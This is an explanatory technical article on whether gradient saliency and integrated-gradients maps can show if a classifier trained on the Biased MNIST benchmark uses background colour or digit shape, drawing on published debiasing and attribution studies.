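# Whether gradient attribution maps show that a biased classifier uses colour or shape

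## The question and the Biased MNIST benchmark

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of several classes. Ordinary training on labelled examples rewards correct labels without specifying which property of the picture should produce them. If two properties both predict the label, the classifier can succeed by using either. An attribution map is a common tool for finding out which one it uses. The map gives every pixel a score meant to express how much that pixel mattered to the output, and the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the picture.

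If almost every 3 in a training set has a blue background and almost no other digit does, a classifier could learn to identify 3s by shape or by colour. Suppose it correctly labels a white 3 on blue from this set, and its attribution map is bright along the strokes. Although this suggests that the classifier recognises the shape, the map of a classifier that only measures how blue the picture is may also be bright there, because the measurement includes the pixels under the strokes and white has a large value in every colour channel. If the background were red instead, a classifier that uses shape would still label the digit as a 3, while one that uses colour would label it as whichever digit usually has a red background.

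### Classifiers, gradients and cues

Each image in this example has 28 by 28 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 2,352 input numbers. The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with coefficients that are adjusted during training. It produces ten raw scores called logits, z₀ to z₉, one for each digit. A final step converts the logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The classifier predicts the digit with the largest logit.

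The gradient of a logit lists its derivatives with respect to the input values. Each derivative is the rate at which the logit changes when one value in one pixel rises slightly. A gradient saliency map displays these derivatives directly. The other method, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference image (the baseline, often all black) to the input image, then multiplies each average by the change in that input value between the two images.

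A cue is any property of the picture that helps to predict the label. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) divide cues into signal and bias. Signal cues are essential to recognising the class, like the shape and skin pattern of a frog. Bias cues are not essential but go along with the class in the data, like the swamp behind most photographed frogs. They tell the two apart by imagining an intervention. A frog moved to a desert is still a frog, so the swamp is a bias cue. Other researchers use "spurious cue" to mean much the same thing as "bias cue". For a digit on a coloured background, the shape of the stroke is the signal and the colour is the spurious cue.

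### How the dataset works

Bahng and colleagues wanted to test ReBias, a training method that discourages a network from using bias cues. This was hard to do with photographs, because real collections already contain biases and gathering enough exceptions, such as photographs of frogs in deserts, is expensive. So they built a dataset in which they could set the strength of the bias. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and coloured the backgrounds.

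Biased MNIST assigns each digit y its own background colour, b(y), from a set of ten distinct colours. Each training image of y receives the background b(y) with probability ρ, the bias strength, and one of the nine other colours with probability 1 − ρ. An image is bias-aligned if its background is the assigned colour and bias-conflicting otherwise. At ρ = 1, every training image has the colour assigned to its digit. At ρ = 0.1, if the other nine colours are chosen with equal probability, all ten colours are equally likely for every digit, so colour carries no information about the label.

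Bahng and colleagues trained at bias strengths (ρ) of 0.99, 0.995, 0.997 and 0.999. If the ten digits are equally common, a rule that ignores shape and names the digit assigned to the background colour is right with probability ρ, so at the highest setting it errs once in a thousand images. Only the bias-conflicting images can push the model to learn shape, and they make up about 1% of the training set at the lowest setting and 0.1% at the highest.

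| Bias strength ρ | Expected bias-conflicting images among 60,000 | Average per digit | Average per pairing of a digit with a non-assigned colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 60 | 6.7 |
| 0.995 | 300 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 0.997 | 180 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 0.999 | 60 | 6 | 0.7 |

There are 90 ways to pair a digit with a colour that is not its own. If the procedure draws each background independently, about half of those pairings never occur in the training set at ρ = 0.999.

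Later papers describe the procedure slightly differently, and the differences affect these counts. *FLAC* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) states that the remaining images get a random colour. Read literally, this gives one in ten of them the assigned colour and lowers the expected 600 to 540. But its unbiased test set uses ρ = 0.1, which is unbiased only under the original rule. *RC2020 Report* (Chakraborty and Das, 2021), a reproduction with the original code, describes ρ = 0 as completely unbiased. That must be a slip, since at ρ = 0 a digit never appears on its assigned colour and a blue background would rule out a 3. The experiments in that report also use 0.1.

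Each trained classifier is evaluated on two test sets. The biased set has the same ρ as the training set, so at ρ = 0.999 only about 10 of its 10,000 images are bias-conflicting, and a classifier can score highly on it using either colour or shape. In the unbiased set, colour is independent of digit. Accuracy on this set, called unbiased accuracy, is 10% for a classifier that uses only colour. About a tenth of the unbiased images are bias-aligned by chance, so Bahng and colleagues also break accuracy down into a grid of ten colours by ten digits, with the same number of images in every cell.

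Each colour has the same overall frequency in training and testing, and only its pairing with digits changes. Bahng and colleagues require this for what they call cross-bias generalisation, to distinguish it from the case where the test pictures come from unfamiliar surroundings. Because the colour frequencies match, a drop in accuracy on the unbiased set cannot come from colours that were absent from training.

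The published description specifies the background colours but not the colour of the strokes. The code that Bahng and colleagues released starts from the original MNIST files, where the digits are light strokes with grey edges on black. The running example uses the simplest case, in which every stroke pixel is pure white, with the maximum value in all three channels, and every other pixel has exactly the background colour. A pure white pixel has the same three values on blue as on red, so by itself it gives no information about the background. A grey edge pixel blended with its surroundings would carry some of both the colour and shape cues.

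Chakraborty and Das consider the dataset too simple because it contains a single, easily identified bias. They add that ρ would have no clear meaning for a dataset with general texture biases, where nobody can list the textures and assign one to each class. This is a fair criticism of a test for training methods, but the simplicity is mostly an advantage when testing attribution maps, because an experimenter can change either cue and leave the other alone. If a map doesn't distinguish colour from shape in this setting, there is little reason to trust it to distinguish fur from grass in a photograph. Success here would be weaker evidence about photographs, because their cues overlap.

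### Datasets with similar names

Several other datasets combine MNIST with colour, and results on one do not necessarily hold for another. In Colored MNIST, the digit is coloured. PyTorch Concepts' implementation, *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.mnist*, starts with a black image and copies the grey digit into either the red or the green channel. Colour and shape then occupy the same pixels, so there is no reason to expect the location of a bright patch in an attribution map to separate them. Biased MNIST puts the colour around the stroke, which makes it tempting to infer from the patch's location whether the classifier uses colour or shape.

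SpuCo, a software package of datasets with spurious correlations, includes a more similar dataset, SpuCoMNIST. Its "spurious feature" is also a coloured background, and its "core feature" is the digit. Users can group digits into classes (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on), make the colour easier or harder to learn, and corrupt a proportion of the labels or digits. A later dataset from the European Conference on Computer Vision, *BiasedMNIST* (without the space), has several biases at once. If an attribution map for that dataset highlights areas outside the digit, it doesn't show which of the biases the classifier uses. Below, Biased MNIST always means the 2020 dataset with one coloured background per image.

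### Colour as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute

Researchers on algorithmic fairness also use Biased MNIST. They study sensitive attributes, also called protected attributes, which are characteristics that a prediction should not depend on. Sarridis and colleagues give race, gender, age and religion as examples that several jurisdictions protect by law, and they use the same term for the background colours of Biased MNIST. They test their training method first on the digits and then on photographs of faces. In one of the face tasks, the classifier has to recognise blond hair and the protected attribute is gender.

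This is justified because the two problems have the same mathematical form. In *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022) use the same symbol, S, for a sensitive attribute such as gender and for a "nuisance factor" in the data. In both cases they aim to reduce the mutual information between S and the activity of a layer in the network. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A method for removing S does not depend on what S stands for, and when S is colour, the researcher knows its value for every image. Bahng and colleagues also connect the two problems, using a sensitive attribute, gender in a job application, as their example of a bias whose value is recorded.

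The analogy is weaker when it comes to changing the attribute. Repainting a digit's background from blue to red leaves the handwriting as it was. There is no comparable operation on a photograph of a person or a job application, because gender and ethnicity are tied to many other features and people disagree about which of those should change with them. A digit's label also stays correct on any background, whereas past hiring decisions may themselves be discriminatory, and Cerrato and colleagues name the perpetuation of historical discrimination as the central worry. A classifier could reproduce such labels faithfully without using a shortcut. The strength of the correlation is also artificial. Even for faces, Sarridis and colleagues had to impose a 90% dependence between label and attribute in one of their datasets, UTKFace, and the digits start at 99%.

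Fairness research also has more than one definition of independence, and on biased data a classifier can satisfy one but not another. One definition requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute, while another requires this only among cases with the same true label. On the biased test set, a classifier that identifies every digit by shape satisfies the second definition but violates the first, because its predictions match the digits and the digits are correlated with colour. A statistical association between predictions and colour is therefore not enough to show that the classifier uses colour, and neither is the fact that colour was available during training. A narrower question applies to both the digits and the fairness setting, namely whether the output would change if only the attribute changed.

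### What the designer of the dataset does not know

The designer of Biased MNIST chose the bias strength and knows the colour and shape cues in each image, as well as exactly which pixels belong to the stroke and which to the background. Nobody knows this much about a collection of photographs. Even so, this knowledge does not give the correct attribution map against which to mark the output of gradient saliency or IG.

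Knowing the dataset and every label a classifier returns is not enough to tell which attribution map is accurate. Imagine a classifier that reads the colour of the top left pixel, which no MNIST digit reaches, and returns the digit assigned to that colour. A second classifier does the same with the average colour of the whole background. Every background is a single flat colour, so the two return the same answer on every image in both test sets, and both depend entirely on colour. Yet an accurate map of the first would put all the score on one pixel, while an accurate map of the second would spread it over several hundred. Choosing between these maps requires knowing how the classifier computes its answer, and a trained network learns that computation rather than having it written by a person.

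Whether a pixel "mattered" also depends on what it is compared with. Changing a blue pixel to red may affect the output a great deal, while changing it to a slightly paler blue may hardly affect it. Gradient saliency measures the effect of very small changes to the picture, whereas IG accounts for the whole change from the baseline, so two maps of the same network can disagree without either being wrong. The averaging classifier requires a further choice, since several hundred pixels supply the same information and losing any one of them would leave the answer unchanged. One could give each pixel an equal share of the credit, or give each of them none because the others suffice.

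## What it means for a classifier to rely on colour

We can test whether a trained network's output depends on colour by repainting the backgrounds of its test images, even though nobody can specify its correct attribution map. The question needs careful wording because people who read attribution maps often hope to find the "discriminative feature" behind a prediction, and that phrase can refer to four different properties of a cue.

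### Four meanings of "discriminative feature"

A cue is predictive if knowing its value helps someone guess the label in the training data. It is encoded if someone can recover its value from the activity inside the network. It is used if changing it changes the output. It is defining if it is what people mean by the label.

Colour in Biased MNIST is extremely predictive of the digit. With ten equally common digits, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Seeing only the background reduces this to H(Y|B) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂((1 − ρ)/9), where Y is the digit and B is the colour. This is 0.11 bits at ρ = 0.99 and 0.015 bits at ρ = 0.999. Once the colour is known, shape can remove only the remaining 0.015 bits at ρ = 0.999. Anyone who calls shape, but not colour, the "true discriminative feature" at that level must therefore mean that shape defines the class, since colour also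 predicts it almost perfectly.

People decide which cue defines a class. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) stress that tasks are never inherent to the data, and they call a training set underspecified when several cues would each give perfect accuracy on it. Biased MNIST is underspecified at ρ = 1, because the same images and labels could equally well train a network to name colours. At ρ = 0.999, shape fits the labels better than colour, but only because of the 60 or so bias-conflicting images. An attribution map cannot reveal which cue defines the class, because it describes the network and not the labellers' intentions. A map showing that a network uses colour may therefore be accurate even though the network uses the wrong cue for the task.

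### Reliance as the effect of an intervention

A classifier relies on colour to the extent that recolouring the background changes its output, and on shape to the extent that swapping the digit does. If x(d, c) is the image of handwritten digit d on background colour c, and zₖ is the logit of class k, then recolouring the background with the handwriting fixed changes the logit by zₖ(x(d, c′)) − zₖ(x(d, c)). Swapping the digit with the background fixed changes it by zₖ(x(d′, c)) − zₖ(x(d, c)). Bahng and colleagues use the same test when they imagine the frog in a desert, but they apply it to the correct label rather than to the classifier's output.

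A classifier can rely on colour in its logits even when changing the colour doesn't change the predicted digit. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from shape and colour. A clearly written 3 adds 8 to z₃, and the background adds 5 to the logit of the digit assigned to its colour. On blue, the colour assigned to 3, z₃ is 13. On red, the colour assigned to 7, z₃ falls to 8 and z₇ is 5. The prediction is still 3, although recolouring has removed more than a third of z₃. If a badly written 3 adds only 4, the same recolouring changes the prediction to 7. Counting changed predictions would therefore miss the reliance on colour in the first case, which matters because gradient saliency and IG are usually applied to a logit.

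The classifier in this example relies on both colour and shape, and one that always answers 3 relies on neither, so the two kinds of reliance are not shares of a fixed total. Recolouring a digit isolates the effect of colour better than changing the digit isolates the effect of shape. An 8 usually covers more of the background than a 1, so if a classifier averages colour over the whole picture, its logits will change slightly when the digit changes, even if it doesn't use shape. The replacement colours should come from the ten used in training, since a network's response to a colour it wasn't trained on may have little to do with the shortcut.

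The unbiased test set is already a kind of randomised recolouring experiment, because its colours are independent of the digits. Apart from sampling noise, any association in it between predictions and colour must come from the classifier's response to colour. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a model as biased if, on unbiased data, the mutual information between prediction and colour differs from that between digit and colour, which is zero here. This test is convenient, but recolouring individual images can detect reliance on colour that it misses. For example, a classifier could assign each colour a number from 0 to 9, add that number to the digit and report the last figure of the sum. If digits and colours are independent and equally common, its predictions carry no information about colour on average, yet changing an image's colour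 always changes the prediction.

### How much the ordinary network relies on colour

Bahng and colleagues trained an ordinary network with four layers of 7 by 7 filters at each of four bias strengths. Its biased accuracy was 100% every time, but its unbiased accuracy ranged from 89.1% down to 10.4%. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Bias strength ρ | Unbiased accuracy, three runs (± standard error) | Implied accuracy on bias-conflicting images | Implied share q decided by colour |
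|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4% ± 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| 0.997 | 33.4% ± 12.1 | 26.0% | 0.74 |
| 0.995 | 72.1% ± 1.9 | 69.0% | 0.30 |
| 0.990 | 89.1% ± 0.1 | 87.9% | 0.11 |

They also trained a network whose filters cover one pixel at a time, which makes it nearly a colour-only classifier. It scored 10% on the unbiased set at every bias strength and 100% on the biased set. A colour-only rule should fail on the 1% of bias-conflicting images in a biased test set with ρ = 0.99, so the 100% score probably covers only bias-aligned images. Their account of the accuracy grid supports this, since it equates biased accuracy with the average over bias-aligned pairs. If so, the score shows only that the network classifies images correctly when colour and shape agree.

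The grid of accuracies by colour and digit has the ten bias-aligned pairs on its diagonal. A colour-only classifier would score 100% on the diagonal and 0% everywhere else. A shape-only classifier would have about the same accuracy for a given digit on every background. Random guessing would give about 10% in all 100 cells. In the grid that Bahng and colleagues published for ρ = 0.997, the ordinary network is more accurate on the diagonal than off it.

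This breakdown also shows that the network at ρ = 0.999 is not guessing, even though its 10.4% accuracy is close to chance. With the diagonal at 100%, the other 90 cells must average (10.4 − 10)/0.9, or about 0.4%. Those cells hold the bias-conflicting images, on which guessing would average about 10%. The network gets almost all of them wrong, as it would if it named the digit assigned to the background colour.

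The table's last column comes from an idealised mixture in which the network follows colour on a share q of images, chosen without regard to how colour and digit are paired, and reads shape on the rest with 99% accuracy. Following colour gives the right answer on a tenth of unbiased images, so unbiased accuracy is 0.1q + 0.99(1 − q), and q = (0.99 − accuracy)/0.89. The 99% is reasonable for a network that has learned shape properly, since the same architecture reached 99.21% when trained with ρ = 0.1 in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto, 2022).

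A network trained on biased data may classify shapes less accurately than assumed, in which case the mixture wrongly attributes some ordinary mistakes to colour. This makes a large difference at ρ = 0.990, where lowering the assumed shape accuracy to 95% reduces q from 0.11 to 0.07. At ρ = 0.997, lowering it to 90% only reduces q from 0.74 to 0.71. Variation between runs matters more there, since one standard error either way gives a range for q of 0.60 to 0.87.

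The mixture also assumes that a single cue decides each image, but a real network probably combines cues. The results at ρ = 0.990 are slight evidence of this. The mixture predicts 99.1% accuracy on bias-aligned images, and the network got 100%, as one would expect if agreement between colour and shape helped the network classify badly written digits. So q is best read as a rough estimate of how often colour decides the answer. It does not measure how much colour contributes to the logits.

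Counting how often the prediction matches the colour avoids the assumption about shape accuracy. Barbano and colleagues use φ, which they call biasness, to measure a model's tendency to follow the bias cue. If we ignore errors unrelated to colour, their formula reduces to φ = (m − 0.1)/0.9, where m is the share of predictions on the unbiased set that match the digit assigned to the background colour. In the idealised mixture, φ equals q. They also scored networks on the unbiased set against the digits and, separately, against the colours. Near ρ = 0.999, accuracy on digits fell to about 10% while accuracy on colours approached 100%, which is direct evidence that the network was classifying by colour.

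Bias strength alone does not determine reliance. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained the same architecture at ρ = 0.997 and got 66.1% unbiased accuracy, about twice the 33.4% that Bahng and colleagues got. The higher accuracy lowers q from 0.74 to 0.37. The supplement to *Bias In, Bias Out?* describes a different optimiser, smaller batches and 100 passes through the training set instead of 80. Any of these differences could explain the gap in accuracy, so a statement about reliance has to be about a particular trained network.

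### Why networks learn colour first

The 99.21% result shows that the architecture can learn shape, so the failure at high ρ is not due to a lack of capacity. Mucsányi and colleagues attribute such failures to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler cues before complex ones. They describe an experiment in which networks preferred colour to scale, scale to shape, and shape to orientation, whatever the architecture or training algorithm. In the proposed explanation, a cue's complexity is the smallest number of parameters a network needs to fit the training labels with that cue. On Biased MNIST, a single background pixel identifies the colour, while recognising a 3 requires combining pixels across the image and allowing for differences in handwriting.

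Barbano and colleagues conclude that a bias is harmful only if it is both easier to learn than the intended cue and strongly correlated with the label. In their experiments, the ordinary network still learned to recognise the digits at moderate values of ρ, and colour became the dominant cue only near the top of the range.

The training loss suggests why the correlation matters so much. Training reduces this loss, a number that measures how little probability the network gives to the correct labels. A network that treats all ten digits as equally likely has a loss of 3.32 bits. The best colour-only rule cuts this by 99.6%, to the 0.015 bits calculated above for ρ = 0.999, which leaves very little for shape to improve. For each image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct digit's logit is proportional in size to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that digit.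 Once colour has brought p close to 1 on the bias-aligned images, those images hardly affect training. Only about 60 bias-conflicting images still push the network strongly towards using shape, and a network with half a million weights may be able to memorise them individually.

Two experiments support the claim about order. Barbano and colleagues grouped training images by the activity they produced inside an ordinary network. They then used the groups as guesses at the background colours when training a second, less biased network. At ρ = 0.995, the second network reached 92.9% unbiased accuracy with groups taken after 10 passes through the data, but only 74.4% with groups taken after 80. The first network probably sorted images mainly by colour early in training and later began to sort them by digit. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a network for a single pass and found that its predictions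 already matched the background colours closely.

### A network can encode a cue without using it

If a network names the wrong digit on a blue background, it may have failed to extract the shape, or colour may have overridden the shape it extracted. De Moura Matos and colleagues tested this by pruning (removing parts of) a trained network. Their method, BISE, leaves all 531,210 weights of an ordinary network unchanged and learns only which of its 240 filters to switch off. It uses the original biased training set, but at ρ = 0.997 it gives a bias-conflicting image about 3,000 times the weight of a bias-aligned one. It also penalises colour information in the activity that reaches the final layer.

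At ρ = 0.997, the full network scored 66.1% on unbiased images. Pruning about a third of its parameters raised this to 90.8%, and q in the mixture fell from 0.37 to 0.09. The remaining weights had not changed, so the filters needed to recognise most digits must already have been present, and other parts of the network had been overriding them.

Choosing among 240 switches could itself count as a form of training, so the search might have built a digit recogniser out of filters that did not amount to one. Random pruning, and pruning the filters with the smallest weights, never improved on the full network, but this shows only that the choice of filters matters. The results at ρ = 0.999 are better evidence against this possibility. The same search reached only 15.7% there, and an earlier pruning method reached only 19.9% even with access to unbiased training data, so the scarcity of bias-conflicting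 images cannot be the whole reason. If switches could produce a digit recogniser from any set of filters, both attempts should have done much better. Most likely, the network at ρ = 0.999 had learned little about shape, although this method would also struggle to isolate shape information spread thinly across filters that also carry colour.

A network can encode colour without basing its answers on it. At ρ = 0.99, De Moura Matos and colleagues attached a second classifier just before the network's last layer and trained it to predict the background colour. On the full network, this classifier was right 97.6% of the time, but the network's unbiased accuracy of 88.9% suggests that colour decided only about a tenth of the network's answers. After pruning, the second classifier was still right 82.1% of the time, though the network's unbiased accuracy had risen to 96.1%. Pruning without the penalty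 on colour information gave almost the same unbiased accuracy, 96.0%. Finding colour information inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the output depends on it.

They had to train that second classifier on images with independent colours, because a test for encoded colour that used biased images would give a positive result for every good digit classifier. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) prove in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks* that I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;B) + H(Y|B), where I is mutual information, Z is the activity inside the network, Y is the digit and B is the colour. The information Z carries about the digit can therefore exceed the information it carries about colour by at most H(Y|B), the uncertainty about the digit that remains once the colour is known. On biased data with ρ = 0.999, that uncertainty is 0.015 bits.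 A network that identifies every digit perfectly by shape has I(Z;Y) = 3.32 bits, so its activity must carry at least 3.31 bits about colour, even if it ignores the background, because the digit almost always predicts the colour.

### What debiasing methods have achieved

Methods that discourage reliance on colour have improved a good deal since 2020. EnD makes a classifier's internal activity less similar for images that share a colour and more similar for images that share a digit but not a colour. Barbano and colleagues extended it to U-EnD, which does the same with guessed colours. The table gives unbiased accuracy in per cent.

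| Method | Reported by | ρ = 0.999 | ρ = 0.997 | ρ = 0.995 | ρ = 0.990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Bahng and colleagues | 10.4 | 33.4 | 72.1 | 89.1 |
| ReBias | Bahng and colleagues | 22.7 | 64.2 | 76.0 | 88.1 |
| EnD | Barbano and colleagues | 52.3 | 83.7 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| U-EnD, early groups | Barbano and colleagues | 55.3 | 85.9 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| BISE | De Moura Matos and colleagues | 15.7 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 96.1 |
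| BISE with further training | De Moura Matos and colleagues | 60.5 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 98.1 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. BISE started from the stronger ordinary network, which scored 66.1% at ρ = 0.997, and, like EnD, it needs colour labels for the training images. U-EnD doesn't use colour labels but, like EnD, is tuned on a set of images with independent colours. De Moura Matos and colleagues' comparison table also swaps Bahng and colleagues' figures for another method, RUBi, at ρ = 0.995 and 0.997. Even so, no method in the table gets much above 60% at ρ = 0.999.

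A network can have high unbiased accuracy and still rely on colour. Bahng and colleagues also tested LearnedMixin, which trains a network alongside a deliberately biased one so that it learns what the biased one misses. At ρ = 0.990 it scored 88.3% on the unbiased set, about the same as the ordinary network, but only 33.6% on the biased set. These figures imply about 94% accuracy on bias-conflicting images. Changing a red 3 to blue, the colour assigned to 3s, would thus often turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The network still depends on colour because it has learned to avoid the digit that the colour suggests. Mucsányi and colleagues propose altering the bias cue and looking for a drop in accuracy. On bias-aligned images, that check would not detect this network's reliance on colour, because recolouring them would raise its accuracy.

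## What a gradient saliency map measures

A gradient saliency map is computed from a single unaltered picture, whereas recolouring tests for reliance by changing the picture and running the network again. For an image x and a class k, the map shows the derivative gᵢ of the logit zₖ with respect to each input value i. If each input value changes by a very small amount δᵢ, the logit changes by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ. Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive article from 2022, compares the gradient method with occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and reruns the network for each part. The gradient method needs much less computation because it gives the derivatives for all the input values at once.

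### Choices that change the picture

Two people can compute gradients from the same network and picture and still end up with different maps. They may, for instance, differentiate different outputs. The gradient of a probability is

∇pₖ = pₖ(∇zₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ).

When the network is confident, pₖ is close to 1, the sum is almost equal to ∇zₖ, and the bracket almost vanishes. In the earlier example of a clear 3 on blue, z₃ was 13. If the other nine logits are 0, their probabilities total about 0.00002, and the gradient of p₃ shrinks by roughly that factor. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) reports that the inventors of the first such maps used probabilities and already recognised this problem, and that later researchers switched to logits to avoid it. The switch also changes which pixels are bright. The bracket subtracts any gradient that all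 the logits share, so a pixel that raises all ten logits equally is bright on a logit map and black on a probability map.

Many maps show only the absolute value or square of each derivative, which hides whether raising the input value would raise or lower the logit. Grabska-Barwińska uses "saliency map" only for unsigned scores and "attribution map" only for signed ones, though many authors use the terms more loosely.

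Each pixel also has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, but a heat map shows only one number per pixel. Common options are to add the derivatives, to take the largest absolute value, or to add the absolute values. Adding the signed derivatives measures the effect of brightening all three channels equally, so it is a poor test for reliance on colour. Suppose a classifier measures redness as red minus half of green minus half of blue. Its three derivatives at every pixel are in the ratio 1 : −½ : −½ and add up to zero, so the map is completely black even though the classifier responds only to colour.

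### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient saliency map measures sensitivity, which is how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel of a given image. People usually want to know how much each pixel contributed to the output, which can be very different. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an attribution as a value for the "relevance" or "contribution" of each input.

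A classifier that uses only colour can still have a tiny gradient if its response to colour has a sharp threshold. For example, suppose its logit is z₃ = 10/(1 + exp(−20(b − 0.5))), where b is the average blue value over the whole picture, from 0 to 1. On a pure blue background b is 1, because the white stroke also has the maximum blue value, and z₃ is almost exactly 10. If the stroke covers 15% of the picture, repainting the background red lowers b to 0.15 and z₃ to about 0.01. But the slope at b = 1 is only 0.009, so extrapolating from the gradient would give a fall of just 0.008. The classifier is so far past its threshold that small changes in blueness make almost no difference. A reader may not notice that the gradient is tiny, because software often rescales each map so that its brightest pixel is white.

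Conversely, the gradient can be large at a pixel that contributes nothing to the logit. Grabska-Barwińska trained a linear classifier on ordinary grey MNIST digits, with no constant terms, so each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values and its gradient is the list of weights. The gradient is therefore the same for a picture of a 3 as for a picture of a 6, and it can be large at a black pixel, whose value of zero adds nothing to the sum. To divide a particular picture's logit among its pixels, she multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, and the products add up exactly to the logit. Integrated gradients has a similar aim for nonlinear networks.

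### Two classifiers that use only colour

Suppose a logit is the mean red value of the picture minus the mean green value minus the mean blue value. Its derivatives at each of the 784 pixels are 1/784 for red and −1/784 for green and for blue. The gradient saliency map therefore has the same value on the stroke as on the background, and it is identical for every digit and colour. The map accurately describes the classifier's sensitivity and does not suggest that the classifier recognises shapes.

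The network with one-pixel filters that Bahng and colleagues trained gives a more misleading result. It has four layers of these filters, followed by a step that averages the results over the whole picture and a final linear layer. Between the filters are batch normalisation, which rescales the activity, and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. After training, batch normalisation ordinarily uses fixed constants, so nothing before the averaging step lets one pixel affect another. Each logit then has the form

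zₖ(x) = aₖ + (1/784) Σₚ φₖ(xₚ),

where xₚ is the colour of pixel p, aₖ is a constant and φₖ is the same function of colour at every position. The gradient at pixel p is ∇φₖ(xₚ)/784, which depends only on the colour of that pixel.

A pure white digit on a uniform background contains two colours, so the map can contain at most two values, one for the stroke and one for the background. These values generally differ because ReLU units make φₖ piecewise linear, and white usually falls on a piece with a different slope from the background colour's. (If both colours fall on the same piece, the map is flat, as it is for the linear classifier.) The map therefore shows a clean silhouette of the digit, even though this network classified only 10.0% of the unbiased test images correctly. Grey edge pixels, where the dataset has them, can add an outline.

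This is derived from the architecture, not from a published experiment. You can check it by shuffling the picture's pixels at random. All ten logits stay the same, because the average doesn't depend on where the pixels are, but the map is shuffled in the same way as the picture. The network can detect nothing about the digit except how many pixels it covers, so the silhouette in the map comes from the image.

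Whether the digit or the background is brighter in the map is also little evidence of whether a network uses colour or shape. One colour-only network of this kind could reward blue, with φ = max(0, blue − red − green), and another could penalise red and green, with φ = −2 max(0, red + green − 0.5). If the stroke covers 15% of the picture, repainting a pure blue background red lowers the logit by 0.85 in both networks. But on the blue picture, the first network has a zero gradient on the white stroke and a non-zero gradient on the background, while the second has the reverse, so their maps highlight opposite parts of the picture.

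The derivation does not hold exactly for the ordinary network that Bahng and colleagues trained, because its 7 by 7 filters mix neighbouring pixels. However, Google PAIR found something similar in a trained classifier of cats and dogs. One of its models relies on the animal's colour, but the model's maps seem to highlight the face and body, which a viewer would probably take as a sign of sensible reasoning. The maps may well highlight the right location, since the colour is on the animal, but they cannot show which property of those pixels the model uses.

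### Whether the brightest pixels matter most

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) reports the most thorough test of gradient saliency. It tests the assumption, which people make whenever they read a gradient saliency map, that input values with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction.

DiffROAR ranks the input values of each image by the size of their gradients. It then uses two copies of the dataset, one keeping only the top k per cent of values in each image and the other only the bottom k per cent, with the rest set to zero. A new network of the same design is trained on each copy, and the score is the test accuracy with the top values minus the test accuracy with the bottom values. A positive score supports the assumption that values with larger gradients are more useful for classification, and a negative score contradicts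 it. A random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on images with missing values, so a drop in its accuracy might only reflect the unfamiliar input.

Shah and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the altered image. The aim is a robust network, which still classifies images correctly after such changes.

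| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR, ordinary training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and much larger |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | About zero at most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs) | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

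On both sets of photographs, new networks therefore learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. The results for photographs changed little when Shah and colleagues used gradients of the loss instead of a logit. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 test with three other network designs. When they kept 20% of the values, ordinary training gave scores of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarial training gave about 15.

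DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the surviving pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume both networks learn the same features. This assumption is especially doubtful for Biased MNIST, because a new network could learn colour from data on which the original had learned shape, and the score would not show the difference. Skipping the retraining does not solve the problem, because the results then varied from one design to another.

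### Feature leakage

To avoid this problem, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew where the useful information was. Each BlockMNIST image has two 28 by 28 pixel blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square patch of lines that is the same for both classes. The blocks are placed in random order.

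Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' maps highlighted only the digit. The results were the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the maps highlighted the null block because other images have a digit in that position. They call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also highlights places where other images carry the signal. They tested this with BlockMNIST-Top, a version of the dataset in which the digit is always in the upper block. Ordinary networks trained on it produced maps that highlighted the digit and not the null block. This is good evidence for leakage, because the null block looks the same in both datasets and the only difference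 is that its position no longer varies. They also considered whether randomness left over from before training might explain the highlighting, but gradients were at least ten times larger after training and unrelated to their earlier values.

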